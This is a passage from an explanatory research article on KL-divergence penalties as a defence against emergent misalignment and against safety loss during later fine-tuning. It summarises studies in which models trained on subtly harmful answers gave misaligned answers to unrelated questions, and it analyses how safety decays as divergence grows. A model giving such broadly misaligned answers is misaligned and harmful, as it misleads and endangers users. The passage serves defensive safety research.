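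Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues ran this test with SFT in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. Each run made one pass over 5,400 examples, about 340 updates, with a rank-32 adapter and a learning rate of 0.0001. The penalty compared the trained model with the original on the training examples. Afterwards, a language model judged answers to 24 open questions unrelated to the training and to new questions from the field used in training.

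The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from the 7-billion-parameter model. "Broad" refers to the unrelated questions and "narrow" to the trained field.

| KL coefficient | Code: broad | Code: narrow | Law: broad | Law: narrow | Medicine: broad | Medicine: narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 51.6 | 25.3 | 22.7 | 19.8 | 51.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 52.5 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 15.4 | 53.4 |
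| 0.03 | 0.5 | 50.2 | 18.4 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 52.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 25.7 | 3.0 | 9.2 | 1.6 | 35.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 7.5 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 5.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |

At a KL coefficient of 0.1, broad misalignment fell by about 90% in every field, and the larger model gave similar results. For code, a coefficient of 0.03 removed most of the broad misalignment and left the narrow behaviour nearly intact. For law, the penalty had little effect on broad misalignment or the narrow behaviour until it was strong enough to suppress both. These results come from single runs. A second run on law at 0.1 gave 2.2% instead of 3.0%.

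The loss plausibly explains the difference between broad and narrow effects. The training text directly favours the narrow behaviour, so a moderate penalty can't outweigh it. But the text doesn't require the model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, so a small pull towards the original model may be enough for training to settle on a solution without them.

The penalty also interfered with some harmless tasks. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on algebra with the operators' meanings swapped, so that a plus sign, for example, meant multiplication. Ordinary SFT reached 30% to 38% on three versions of the task, while SFT with a coefficient of 0.1 stayed at 0% or 1%. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, which the model could not answer at all before training. Accuracy reached 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

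The stated loss doesn't easily explain the complete failure on algebra. If the reference model gives the correct token a probability of one in a thousand, the loss −ln q + 0.1 · kl(q, 0.001) is lowest when q, the trained model's probability for that token, is about 97%. If the reference probability is one in a million, the optimum is still 69%. Something else probably contributed, such as a short run or the way the software averages the two terms over tokens.

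All of these misalignment results come from SFT. Kaczér and colleagues also ran GRPO, but only to see whether the penalty slowed learning on GSM8K. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 problems, with four responses each and a learning rate of 0.000005. Averaged over three seeds, accuracy went from 66% to 91% without a penalty, 88% at β = 0.1, 78% at 0.3 and 61% at 1. A penalty of 0.1 therefore preserved most of the accuracy gain in this small run, but they did not test its effect on broad misalignment in reinforcement learning.

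The protection may not last, either. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which a little further training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread. Adding 5% carefully chosen ordinary conversations to the training data worked about as well as the penalty and left the narrow behaviour in place, although more of the answers were incoherent. Emergent misalignment is sensitive to details of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, but much of that effect disappeared when the researchers made the responses similar in length.

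### A KL budget for later fine-tuning

None of the safety studies above plots behaviour against measured divergence, but Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) did so in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*. They first trained four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and a Mistral model, to be safe, using GRPO on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. They then fine-tuned these models on GSM8K without a KL penalty, for one or two passes, with and without LoRA, at learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.00006.

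Safety and helpfulness both fell as the per-token KL divergence from the safety-trained model grew, and larger models lost less. Most runs ended below 0.3 nats per token. Helpfulness nearly collapsed in every model around that value, so Sabbaghi and colleagues took it as the KL budget, the largest divergence a sensible fine-tuning run would reach.

This budget marks where a model stops being useful. It is not a safe distance, because safety was already declining at much smaller distances. It is also very large, at 60 nats for a 200-token response. Even 0.02 nats per token, the low end of their usual range, adds up to 4 nats over the same response, which would allow a behaviour's frequency to rise from 1% to 93%.

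Their proposal is to prepare the first model for whatever fine-tuning comes later. Ordinary training maximises the expected reward of the policy π itself. Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO) instead maximises the lowest expected reward among all policies Q whose average divergence KL(Q ‖ π) is at most ρ. The worst such policy has the form

Q(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp(−r(x, y)/λ)

This is the exponentially tilted policy with the sign reversed, so it favours low-reward responses. The parameter λ falls as the permitted divergence ρ grows. Substituting Q back replaces the expected reward with

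−λ ln E[exp(−r/λ)]

which penalises a policy for occasional bad responses. Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 0.9, while another earns 1 in nine responses out of ten and 0 in the tenth. Their expected rewards are equal. With λ = 0.2, the first still scores 0.9 but the second scores only 0.45, because a later fine-tuning run could easily make its bad responses more common.

Models trained with FRPO at λ = 0.2 kept more of their safety than GRPO-trained ones after fine-tuning on GSM8K or on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Mistral scored 56.2% on GSM8K after FRPO and fine-tuning, and 55.5% after GRPO and fine-tuning, so learning less does not explain the difference in safety. FRPO also protected mathematical ability. After further SFT on code, accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 73.0% to 42.3% for a GRPO-trained model and to 64.5% for an FRPO-trained one, while both improved equally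 at programming.

I find the experiments more convincing than the formula used to choose λ. When ρ, the divergence over a whole response, is small, the best λ is roughly the standard deviation of the reward divided by √(2ρ). Sabbaghi and colleagues use a standard deviation of 0.07 and divergences of 0.02 to 0.3, which gives λ between 0.09 and 0.35, a range that includes the value that worked best. But these divergences are per token. For 100-token responses the formula would give about 0.01 to 0.035, so the match between the first range and the experiments does not confirm the theory.

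Sabbaghi and colleagues found that safety behaviour held up better under later fine-tuning when they allowed more KL divergence during the initial safety training, within the range that kept the model helpful. A strong KL penalty restricted the policy too much for FRPO to find a robust one.

### Whether a small divergence means a safe model

The first problem with inferring unchanged safety from a small KL divergence is that a divergence measured on mathematics problems does not limit changes in the model's responses to harmful requests. In the emergent misalignment experiments, a KL penalty on legal questions greatly reduced bad answers to unrelated questions, but this effect depends on how the model generalises.

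Measuring the divergence on harmful requests would solve this problem, but a rare behaviour can become several times more common even when the divergence is small. By the two-outcome calculation, the rise from 9.9% to 15.7% that Cho and colleagues measured requires only 0.016 nats. Over a 500-token answer, this is 0.00003 nats per token, about 600 times less than the low end of the range in the runs by Sabbaghi and colleagues. The rise to 50.3% after SFT requires only 0.52 nats. The actual divergences were surely larger, but the first change might not show up in a per-token log rounded to three decimals.

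A successful penalty can leave the same kind of gap. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model in the misalignment study gave misaligned answers to 0.08% of the unrelated questions, apparently two in 2,400. After training on law with the penalty, the rate was 2.2% in one run and 3.0% in another. This is far below the 25.3% reached without the penalty, but still roughly 30 times the original rate. An increase from 0.08% to 2.2% requires a KL divergence of only 0.05 nats.

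Two runs with similar KL divergences can also differ in how much they reduce safety and helpfulness. When Sabbaghi and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold in fine-tuning Mistral on Alpaca, the KL divergence and the loss of safety increased only slightly, but helpfulness fell much further.

Direct tests of behaviour avoid these problems, but small tests can miss rare failures. If a model responds safely to all 250 harmful requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. A failure rate that was 0.1% before training could therefore have risen twelvefold without being detected.
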